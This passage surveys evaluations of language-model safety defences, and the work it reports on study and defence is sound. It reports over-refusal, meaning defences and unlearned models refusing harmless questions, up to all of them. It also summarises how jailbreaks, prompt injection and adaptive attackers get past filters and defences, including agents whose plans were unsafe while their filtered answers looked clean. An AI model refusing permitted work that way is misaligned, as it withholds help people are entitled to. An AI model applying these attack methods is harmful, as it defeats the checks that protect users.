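XSTest can still show the effect of an added defence. In CASCADE's second test, neither of the two newer models refused any safe question when undefended. They refused 7% to 8% with the security and usefulness combinations and 1.2% with the low-memory combination, but the low-memory combination reduced usefulness on ordinary instructions the most. Which combination has the mildest side effects therefore depends on the measure, and a study that reported only one measure would not have shown this.

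Ordinary benchmarks can miss over-refusal. A mathematics problem, for example, contains nothing that sounds dangerous, so it does not trigger an overcautious defence. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in many words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Self-Reminder adds a safety reminder to the prompt, and RPO adds a string of text optimised to resist attacks. With either defence, the model refused less than 1% of science, mathematics and programming questions. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, Self-Reminder raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points and RPO by 16, from a starting rate of 12%.

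These figures come from a sample of 180 questions, in which refusals rose from 22 to 37 with one defence and to 51 with the other. The increase to 51 is clear, but the increase to 37 is only just larger than chance could plausibly produce if the samples were independent. RPO also raised refusals on both other models in the study, while Self-Reminder raised them on a close relative of LLaDA-8B but not on Dream-7B.

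### Sixteen defences on one model

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success, over-refusal and overhead for the same 16 defences. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average over nine attacks on 50 harmful requests. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model refused fully or partly.

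| Defence | ASR | Over-refusal | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| Self Eval | 17.8% | 5.2% | 14.4 s |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 s |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 s |
| Paraphrase | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 s |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% | 59.3 s |
| JBShield | 3.6% | 87.6% | 11.0 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100.0% | 14.2 s |

Over-refusal, the share of safe questions a defence refuses, ranges from 5.2% to 100%. The highest rate came from Prompt Guard, an input filter that blocked all the safe questions. This may reflect the set-up more than the filter, because Luo and Han's low-memory combination, which includes Prompt Guard 2, refused only 1.2% of the same questions. The two studies may have used different versions or thresholds, which a defence's name alone doesn't specify.

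At the other end, the model wrongly refused 7 fewer of the 250 questions with Self Eval than without a defence, a difference that could easily be chance. On the other model in the study, Qwen3.5-4B, over-refusal rose from 2.4% to 4.4% with Self Eval.

Mia and colleagues also combined security, usefulness and efficiency into an overall score. This score is a poor guide to protection against jailbreaks, because its security part uses XSTest's plainly worded unsafe questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the undefended model answered only 2.5% of those questions, but its ASR against the nine attacks was 34%. It still ranked second overall, ahead of every defence except Self Eval.

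### Time and memory

SmoothLLM is slow because it has the model respond to several randomly altered copies of each prompt. It made Llama 3.1 8B about four times slower and Qwen3.5-4B about eleven times slower (825 seconds per response, up from 72). SafeProbing added only two seconds on Llama but nearly doubled the response time on Qwen. A delay measured on one model can therefore be a poor estimate of the delay on another.

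A defence can make a model faster by making it refuse more questions, because a refusal takes less time to write than an answer. Llama responded faster with JBShield than with no defence, but it also refused 88% of the safe questions. Researchers can avoid this distortion by comparing times only on questions that the model answered both with and without the defence.

A defence's memory use can be a bigger problem than the delay it adds. The filters in CASCADE's security combination total 43 billion parameters, over five times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model on which Luo and Han measured the delay. Some parts of such a combination also add little protection. When a third output filter, which generates reasoning before its verdict, was added to two others, the average cut in ASR rose from 83.7% to 86.7%, but the added delay rose from 0.13 to 1.85 seconds, so a company that needs quick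 replies might reasonably leave it out.

### How the weights change the winner

Suppose a developer scores each defence on Llama 3.1 8B by

penalty = w × ASR + (1 − w) × over-refusal,

where w is the weight on safety and a lower penalty is better. With the figures from Mia and colleagues, the penalties are:

| Weight on safety (w) | Self Eval | SafeProbing | Paraphrase | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
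| 5% | 5.8 | 6.3 | 31.6 | 95.0 |
| 50% | 11.5 | 5.8 | 16.9 | 50.0 |
| 90% | 16.5 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| 99.5% | 17.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Each of the four defences has the lowest penalty in one row, and none of the other 12 would have the lowest penalty at any weight. SafeProbing has the lowest penalty for weights between about 9% and 86%, so it's a good choice for a developer who doesn't know exactly how to weigh the two.

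The weight is easier to choose with a concrete example. If the model receives 100 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests for every attack, SafeProbing beats Paraphrase unless one harmful answer is more than about 600 times as bad as one needless refusal. A harmful answer from a model that helps people with recipes is probably far less bad than that, so SafeProbing would be the better choice. But if the model could give real help with a biological weapon, a harmful answer may be far worse than 600 needless refusals, and Paraphrase would be better even though it refuses a third of the safe questions.

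The lower limit of 9% is less reliable than the upper one because it depends on the gap in over-refusal between Self Eval and SafeProbing, which is just three questions. The calculation also leaves out response time, on which Paraphrase does much worse than SafeProbing.

### What a fixed set cannot show

A fixed set of attacks misses attackers who adapt to the defence, and it can also lose its value once developers train on it. Chao and colleagues hope their library will help people train safer models, but a defence trained on those prompts could score well on them without resisting new ones. Mazeika and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a model to resist GCG. GCG's success rate against that model was only 5.9%, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, but the training helped less against attacks that work differently, such as PAIR.

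Attacks also go out of date. In CASCADE, AIM succeeded on every request to Vicuna but on none to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Without AIM, the same requests succeeded 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4, so AIM made them less likely to succeed. Even a defence that did nothing would get a perfect score against AIM on GPT-4o.

Most fixed sets are also scored only on the final answer, which is too narrow for an agent that plans, stores notes and uses tools. Mia and colleagues tested an attack called TRACE on such an agent. With Self Eval switched on, none of the agent's final answers were harmful, but 94% of its plans were unsafe. If an agent can act on a plan before the filter checks its answer, the defence may give no protection even when the ASR is zero.

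## What happens when the test questions are changed

A fixed set of questions limits a test of unlearning much as a fixed set of attacks limits a test of a jailbreak defence. A model may fail every question in the benchmark and still reveal the same facts when asked differently. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed only the questions they put to unlearned models. They assumed a harmless user who writes ordinary English on the benchmark's own topic, which rules out optimised prompts and relearning. This is about the weakest threat model, so a method that fails under it is unlikely to withstand a real attacker.

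### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Each question in TOFU is about one invented author, whom the model should either forget or remember. Thaker and colleagues joined two such questions into one prompt. In their example, the first question asks for the name of an author born in Astana, whom the model should forget, and the second asks for the name of an author born in Accra, whom it should remember. A retrained model made up an answer to the first question and got the second right, which is the ideal result. A model trained to prefer refusals responded only that it wasn't sure it could help. With ECO, a method that uses a classifier to recognise questions about authors to be forgotten and scrambles them, the model named both authors correctly.

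Over the whole test, ECO and the refusal-trained model did well on retained questions asked alone but much worse on the same questions in pairs, mainly because they tended to refuse the entire prompt. Gradient ascent scored lower on single questions, but pairing hardly affected its score.

To test unlearning on WMDP, Thaker and colleagues edited harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. They first removed questions containing "not" or "except", where the new option might have been correct. The overall accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell by 28 points, to near chance, while the base model's accuracy generally rose. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks fell below chance in every category. These results fit the way RMU works, because a single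 forget-set term may be enough to trigger the noise that RMU trains into the model's activations.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with Thaker's, turned these experiments into a benchmark called BLUR. It has paired questions for TOFU, WMDP, a Harry Potter benchmark and RWKU, which covers 200 famous people. The team scored answers to retained questions by how much of the base model's answer the unlearned model reproduced in the same order. On the Harry Potter questions, gradient ascent scored 0.31 when the retained question was asked alone and 0.14 when it was part of a pair. On RWKU, its score fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

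These drops probably overstate the damage. The published results include no score for the base model on paired questions, and its answers can change too. In one example, it worded Euler's theorem quite differently when the question came after one about a virus. Without that score, it's impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from unlearning.

### High scores without unlearning

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a method can do very well on a benchmark by exploiting how its questions are written. Nearly every question-and-answer pair in TOFU includes the author's full name, so the researchers left the model unchanged and added a filter that searches the question and the model's answer for the names of forgotten authors. If it finds one, it replaces the answer with a refusal. With 2 or 10 authors to forget, the filter blocked every forget-set question. With 20, it missed one question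 in 400, which used only a surname. It never blocked a question about the other authors.

The filter would fail TOFU's comparison with a retrained model, but it is a useful baseline for any method evaluated only on how often the model answers correctly. If a new method can't beat a search for names, its benchmark results are no reason to prefer it. A held-out test for such a filter needs questions whose text and answers both omit the name, such as a yes-or-no question about "the author born in Astana".

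A prompt is another baseline that takes little compute. *Opt-Out* (2024) compares trained methods with an instruction to refuse questions about the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction raised the forgetting score from 45.5 to 64.8 and left the retention score almost unchanged at 51.3. One version of NPO reached 89.7 on forgetting, but its retention score was zero.

The second demonstration involved the first version of ECO, whose developers had built its WMDP classifier from the test questions instead of the documents supplied for unlearning. The test software adds a line naming the topic to every question. Many of the retained topics had "college" in their names, such as "college biology", while the forget-set topics did not, and the classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the added line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected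 from random guessing.

They then trained a simple classifier on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. It reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%, though it did worse than RMU on cybersecurity. But a classifier trained only on WMDP's documents could not tell the two kinds of question apart. Holding back some questions is therefore only a partial safeguard, because the rest still reveal the test's format. The final test also needs questions in a format the developers haven't seen, without any text that the software adds to only one group.

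### Reaching a forgotten fact by another route

A user may also ask for a forgotten fact indirectly. *Breaking Chains* (2024) was an early comparison of unlearning methods on direct and multi-step questions. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate such questions from what the model knew before unlearning. To test whether a model has forgotten Stephen King, they do the following:

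1. Ask the original model about King and break its answers into simple facts, such as "Stephen King wrote *The Shining*".
2. Ask about the people and things in those facts, and repeat, to build a network of linked facts.
3. Follow the links to write questions of one, two or three steps. A two-step question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.
4. Keep only questions that the original model can answer, and put them to the unlearned model.

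On questions about RWKU's famous people, the original Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 98.6% with one step to 97.2% with two and 84.1% with three. The average across 12 unlearning methods rose with each extra step, from 20.1% to 27.0% and then 33.9%. Using a less familiar name for something in the middle of a two-step question added another 2.4 points.

Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disrupts the middle layers, where the model usually works out the answer to a direct question. With two-step questions, the model seemed to identify the book in the early layers and the author in later ones. This is only a possible explanation, because they did not test whether disrupting those layers would close the gap.

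The same network can reveal side effects. When the model was told that it no longer knew the person, its accuracy on one-step questions fell to 14.7%, lower than with all but one of the other methods. But it also answered only 34.2% of questions about facts one step away from the forgotten ones, compared with an average of 61.7% across all 12 methods.

Another type of test checks whether a forgotten fact can be inferred from what the unlearned model retains, without the model stating it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected the related claims that a model retained and had a judge model rate, from 0 to 5, how well the forgotten fact followed from them. One model had lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It retained the claims that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place,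 and the judge inferred the forgotten fact from these. In most of the settings tested, unlearning was at least 20% less effective by this measure than by direct questions, and in more than half it was over 30% less effective. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students on a sample of 50 facts.

However, a model retrained without the target fact would still know the related ones, and the judge could make the same inference from them. A low score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a method has failed to match a retrained model. A low score matters more when the aim is to stop anyone from working out the fact, as with a private address. The Stephen King questions are different because the model should have lost the link between King and his book.

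### Follow-up questions and longer conversations

Ordinary users also tell a model that it is wrong, or ask whether it is sure. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested both responses on WMDP's biology questions. A Llama 3 8B model unlearned with NPO got 24.9% right at first. After they told it which answers were wrong and had it choose again from the remaining options, its total score rose to 70.2%.

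Part of that rise is due to chance. A model that guessed would get 25% right at first and then a third of the other 75%, for a total of 50%. Accuracy on the second attempts alone is a clearer measure. The NPO model got 60% of them right and a model unlearned with RMU got 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Asking the model to reconsider gives stronger evidence, because the request contains no hint about which answers are wrong. The NPO model's accuracy rose by 22.9 points when it changed only 26% of its answers, so at least 88% of the changes were from wrong to right. A model that had lost the knowledge could not do this. But the effect depends on the model, as the same method on Zephyr 7B gained less than half a point.

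Asking the Llama model unlearned with RMU to reconsider its answers did not improve its score. However, when told that an answer was wrong, the model picked a different one only 18% of the time, compared with 99% with NPO. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than deeper forgetting.

Another test placed a conversation before each test question. The RMU model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 23%, slightly below chance, when the conversation was about the biology it was trained to unlearn, and rose to 61% when it was about sociology. Earlier messages unrelated to most of the test questions therefore moved RMU from the highest MMLU score of the seven unlearned Llama models to the lowest.

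The comparison with gradient ascent and NPO isn't entirely fair to RMU. Models unlearned with those two methods scored only 25% to 30% on MMLU before any conversation, so they had lost much of their general knowledge along with the biology. Conversation raised their biology scores by up to 8 points on Llama, but it often raised their MMLU scores as well. Some of the apparent recovery may just be a damaged model working better with more context. To separate recovered knowledge from this general improvement, researchers would have to start from models with similar retained performance.

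### When the ranking changes

For someone choosing a method, a change in the ranking matters more than a drop that affects all methods equally. Questions that require longer chains of facts seem to change the ranking very little. Shah and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between their forgetting scores and RWKU's, and 0.79 between theirs and TOFU's (1 would mean the same ranking). In their RWKU results, one-step and three-step accuracy have a correlation of about 0.97 across the 12 methods.

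In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the effect of counting related facts depended on the model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the five methods kept the same order in all four training set-ups. On Llama 3 8B, the order changed in all four, and in one of them gradient ascent went from fourth to first. But all five methods scored below 0.06 there, on a scale where 1 is complete unlearning, so the new order means little.

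Other kinds of reasoning can change the ranking of methods much more. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods with direct questions and six kinds of multi-step question. The table shows what percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's original accuracy each method removed, so higher numbers mean more forgetting. Elimination questions require the model to rule out candidates and infer the one left. Backward questions require it to reason from a false consequence to a false premise. The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. PALU and AS are newer methods that act on selected tokens.

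| Method | Direct | Chain of facts | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| AS | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

The three best methods on direct questions were the three worst on elimination questions. On questions that chain facts together, only second and third place swapped, which agrees with Shah and colleagues, whose multi-step questions were all chains. The ranking changed less on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, where task vectors came first on direct questions and on four of the six other kinds. (A negative number means that accuracy rose after unlearning.)

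These percentages don't show whether the model lost the facts or the ability to reason. In one experiment, PALU halved the model's score on a general reasoning test, and a model that can no longer reason will fail multi-step questions about anything. To tell the two apart, Qian and colleagues would need to ask the same kinds of question about facts the model was meant to keep.

BLUR reports two clearer reversals in ranking. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with options altered using a list of forget-set terms. RMU's accuracy on the retained questions fell from 61% to 50%, while the scores for gradient ascent and NPO moved by less than a point, so RMU went from ahead of both to behind both. On TOFU, gradient ascent was the worst of five methods when retained questions were asked alone (0.32) but third when the questions were asked in pairs (0.31), because the other four each lost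 about 0.2. The ranking therefore seems most likely to change when a new question exposes a weakness of one mechanism, such as RMU's reaction to particular words.

### Whether every evaluation is this fragile

Language models are generally sensitive to wording. Changing the order of the options can alter a score on an ordinary knowledge test, for example, and nobody concludes that the model lacks the knowledge. Thaker and colleagues accept that general evaluations are fragile too, but they argue that this fragility only means variable results for an ordinary ability, while a single wording that extracts private data is already a breach of privacy.

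They also point out that unlearning can make a model more fragile. This argument is better because they tested it. The same altered options that lowered RMU's accuracy by 28 points generally raised the base model's. The results for multi-step questions also support it, since accuracy rose with extra steps only after unlearning. The reply still partly applies to BLUR's paired questions, where the base model's score is missing.

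### Building a held-out test

Thaker and colleagues recommend testing with several question formats and with a held-out set in formats that developers haven't seen. For example, a developer could tune a method on multiple-choice questions and then test it with short written answers, multi-step questions and follow-ups such as "are you sure?"

Testing on new topics needs a different procedure, because a model is only meant to forget what is in its forget set. The researcher has to choose the method's settings using one forget set, then run the whole method again on another with the same settings. With TOFU, this could mean tuning on one group of 20 authors and reporting results for a different 20. The second run shows whether the settings also work for a group they weren't tuned on.

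Questions that mix forgotten and retained material need a separate score for each part, because a single score could hide the fact that a model refuses everything. The original model, and a retrained model if one exists, should answer the same questions so that the difficulty of the new wording isn't counted against the method.

Generating questions automatically makes it easier to keep them unseen during tuning. *From Chaos to Clarity*, by Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, also uses a network of facts to generate questions for auditing unlearning. Shah and colleagues' questions covered about 78% of the facts tested in RWKU and 66% of those in TOFU, without using either benchmark's templates. But their approach relies on the original model's descriptions of a subject, which works well for celebrities and poorly for specialist subjects such as those in WMDP. A published set of generated questions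 can also become a tuning target, so researchers would have to generate new ones for each comparison.

Some mixed questions have no agreed right answer. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking a model that has unlearned bioweapons whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon. Whoever builds the test has to decide what the model should say before scoring any method.

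## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

The altered questions in the previous section came from a harmless user. Someone who wants a harmful answer can read the refusal, guess what caused it and try something else. An adaptive test lets the attacker do this. In a strict adaptive test, the attacker also knows how the defence works.

### The lesson from image classifiers

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows the design of the system, because designs leak and because a test against an attacker who doesn't know the design partly measures that lack of knowledge. Researchers had to relearn this with image classifiers. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many papers proposed defences against such changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference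 that year and got past seven of them. Some had only made the standard attack algorithms fail, so they looked robust in the original tests.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that research on language models has repeated the mistake by testing defences on old prompts, or on generic attack algorithms with small compute budgets. Language model defences are also harder to test properly than image defences were. An algorithm that used little compute could break most image defences more reliably than a person could, but automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and skilled people often do better. There is no single strong attack that everyone could agree to run.

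### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Some guard against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page hijacks a model working for someone else. The defences rely on special prompts, training on known attacks, filters, or a secret the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. They succeeded 71% of the time against the filter PIGuard, which held up better than most.

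Against MELON, a defence that relies on a secret, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues say. They followed each original paper's test, chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. The difference from the original results also reflects several changes at once, since the new attackers had more attempts as well as better-aimed ones.

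### Fixed and adaptive results side by side

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) helps to separate those changes. In the fixed test, the researchers sent each of 300 HarmBench requests once. In the adaptive test, another language model, Mistral 7B, had up to ten attempts at each request, read every reply and stopped at the first success. This attacker was black-box and was not told which defence was in place, so it was much weaker than the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study.

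They ran both tests on Self-Reminder, Spotlighting and a layered defence. Spotlighting marks the user's message as data rather than instructions. The layered defence combines Spotlighting with a safety reminder, then has the model reread its own answer in a separate context and withhold it if it seems harmful. The last two columns show the percentage reduction in attack success rate (ASR) relative to the undefended model.

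| Model and defence | Fixed ASR | Adaptive ASR | Cut, fixed | Cut, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | – | – |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 31% | 19% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 40% | 24% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 71% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | – | – |
| Self-Reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 63% | 66% |
| Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 68% | 34% |
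| Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 82% | 75% |

On Qwen, the defences keep their order under adaptive attack but lose a good deal of their protection, by an amount that depends on the measure. Bayoumi and colleagues write that the fixed test shows roughly three times more protection than the defences provide, but the relative cuts in risk shrink by a factor of only about 1.7 or 1.8. In percentage points, the layered defence prevents slightly more under adaptive attack (29 points against 24), because the undefended model does so much worse. The fixed test badly understates the remaining risk, which for the layered defence is 45% rather than 10%.

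On Llama, the fixed test is also misleading for choosing a defence. It showed no clear difference between Self-Reminder and Spotlighting, but the adaptive attacker beat Spotlighting nearly twice as often, while Self-Reminder lost none of its relative protection. The layered defence's 4.7-point lead over Self-Reminder on this model could be due to chance.

### More attempts or better ones

In all eight combinations of model and defence, the adaptive attacker's first attempt came within 7 points of the fixed result, and the rest of the rise came from later attempts. To test whether the attacker was learning from the replies, Bayoumi and colleagues did a further run on Qwen with 100 of the requests, in which they hid the replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed.

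| Requests that succeeded, out of 100 | No defence | Layered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Most of the rise therefore came from having more attempts. The seven extra successes against the layered defence may be a real effect of reading the replies, but 100 requests are too few to tell. The study also lacks a resampling baseline, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from new wording and how much from repetition.

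Some of the rise may be due to classifier errors. The same classifier determined when the attack stopped and scored the final results, so a single false alarm among ten responses counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend distinguishing the evaluation used to guide an attack from the one used to report its result. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that using one classifier throughout does not affect the comparisons, but this is true only if the classifier makes similar errors on every defence.

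### The price in refusals

The next table compares the extra refusals of XSTest's safe questions with the protection gained against the adaptive attacker. Both are in percentage points, relative to the undefended model.

| Model and defence | Extra refusals | Fall in ASR | Refusals per point of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Self-Reminder | 1.2 | 14.0 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, Spotlighting | 2.8 | 17.6 | 0.16 |
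| Qwen, layered | 10.0 | 29.3 | 0.34 |
| Llama, Self-Reminder | 14.8 | 31.4 | 0.47 |
| Llama, Spotlighting | 5.6 | 16.4 | 0.34 |
| Llama, layered | 17.6 | 36.0 | 0.49 |

On Qwen, stronger defences add more refusals per point of protection, and the average understates this rate for the last step. Moving from Spotlighting to the layered defence adds 7.2 points of refusals for 11.7 points of protection, or 0.62 per point. Self-Reminder's very low rate on Qwen is based on three extra refusals out of 250 questions, and its rate on Llama is among the higher ones.

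The number of refusals a defence adds per point of protection also depends on the attacker. On Llama, the layered defence adds about 1.0 refusal per point in the fixed test, twice as many as in the adaptive test, because the fixed test has fewer successful attacks to prevent.

Using only the check on the model's answer might keep much of the layered defence's protection with fewer wrongful refusals, but the study doesn't test that. The check caused only 16 of the layered defence's 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama, yet it lowered the ASR from 18.3% to 9.7% in the fixed test on Qwen.

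### Fifteen rounds against stronger models

Both models in that study are small. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an ICML 2026 benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. In each of 21 scenarios, the defender has a job, such as sorting support tickets, and the attacker controls some of the text the defender reads. Every combination of attacker, defender and scenario ran five times, with up to 15 rounds per run.

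| Defender | ASR after 1 round | ASR after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Scoring only the first round would have left almost nothing to compare. Attack success was still rising at round 15, so the figures in the second column are not upper limits.

Learning from earlier rounds helped attackers much more here than in Bayoumi and colleagues' study. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their previous attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while attackers without that history never succeeded. Both had 15 attempts per run. This may be because small models fail fairly often against any fresh attempt, while stronger models rarely fail unless the attacker builds on earlier attempts. Neither study tested this explanation.

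The defender's memory also affects the result. By default the attacker opens a new session for each round, so the defender never sees the earlier attempts. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember those attempts, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31%. The result of an adaptive test is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know what each side could remember.

The defenders also have opposite weaknesses that the averages don't show. The researchers repeated two scenarios with more runs, 60 per defender. In one, Opus leaked a secret in 30 runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In the other, Gemini accepted a forged claim of authority in 26 runs, compared with 1 for GPT-5.4 and none for Opus. The researchers picked these scenarios because the first results had differed so much, but the differences persisted in the larger repeat.

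### Paying people to break a defence

Anthropic has published the most detailed human tests of a jailbreak defence, its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's message and another checks the answer as the model generates it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

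In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. They were asked to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

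However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. Sharma and colleagues tested that version with automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% to under 5%, but they did not run another bounty. The strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems.

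A public contest followed in February 2025, in which people tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares the paper's title, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000.

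*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which screens every conversation with a classifier that runs on the model's activations and needs very little compute. Only suspicious conversations go to a larger classifier. The table compares this design with earlier ones. A high-risk finding is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

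| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Traffic refused | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, for rewards of up to $35,000. The one high-risk finding took 30 hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

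The saving in compute is clearly large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because one finding is very little data. At the previous generation's rate of findings, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none (treating findings as independent). At the two-stage version's rate, that chance would be nearly 50%. The questions, the rewards and the protected model had also changed between contests.

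Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The improvement is much smaller when measured against their own version of the previous generation, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

### What a contest adds to a benchmark

A benchmark contains only attacks that people have already thought of, and usually tests only the component its builders had in mind. People competing for money will exploit anything that works. During the first bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this bug. Many of the best-scoring reports also scored well more because the automatic grading was weak than because the filters failed.

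Contests also measure how much effort it takes to break a defence. Against the previous generation, people found four attacks that got the model to answer every question, after 27 hours on average. Knowing that a break takes a skilled person several days of work is more useful to a company than an attack success rate from a list of old prompts.

But a contest in which nobody wins is weak evidence of safety, since the result depends on who entered. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, yet Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The reward rules can also limit what participants look for. In the first bounty, an answer qualified for payment if it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so participants had little reason to look for anything better.

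Other features make a contest easier than a real attack. Anthropic points out that its public contest gave people quick feedback from an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker would have to find out on their own whether the instructions worked. The company also left the filters unchanged during the contest, although in normal use it could update the filters and investigate suspicious accounts.

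For these reasons, contests are better at finding failures than at ranking defences. Companies increasingly run them continuously. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has a standing offer for universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents.

### Whether adaptive tests can be standardised

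The main objection to adaptive testing is that the result depends on the tester. A careless tester makes a weak defence look strong, and developers who test their own defence have little incentive to break it. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, for example, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in their contest collectively succeeded every time. In Jain and colleagues' competition on a single model, success rates differed by 23 percentage points between the entrants' attack programs.

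*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) also complains that after so many image defences had been broken, reviewers expected new ones to be almost perfect, and researchers lost the motivation to make partial improvements.

Saving successful adaptive attacks and reusing them doesn't solve the problem, because the saved attacks don't adapt to a new target. Jain and colleagues found that successful sequences worked 67% of the time when replayed on the model they came from, but only 12% of the time on the other models.

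A fixed budget is more promising. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) give every attack the same number of calls to the target model and plot success rate against calls used. They count these calls because every black-box attack needs them and anyone can observe them, and they report calls to the attacker's own helper models separately. The curve is useful because the ranking of attacks can change as the number of calls grows. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a language model to search for prompts, had a success rate of 60.5% after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack based on random changes. After 100 calls, TAP reached 91.5% and the random attack reached 96.0%.

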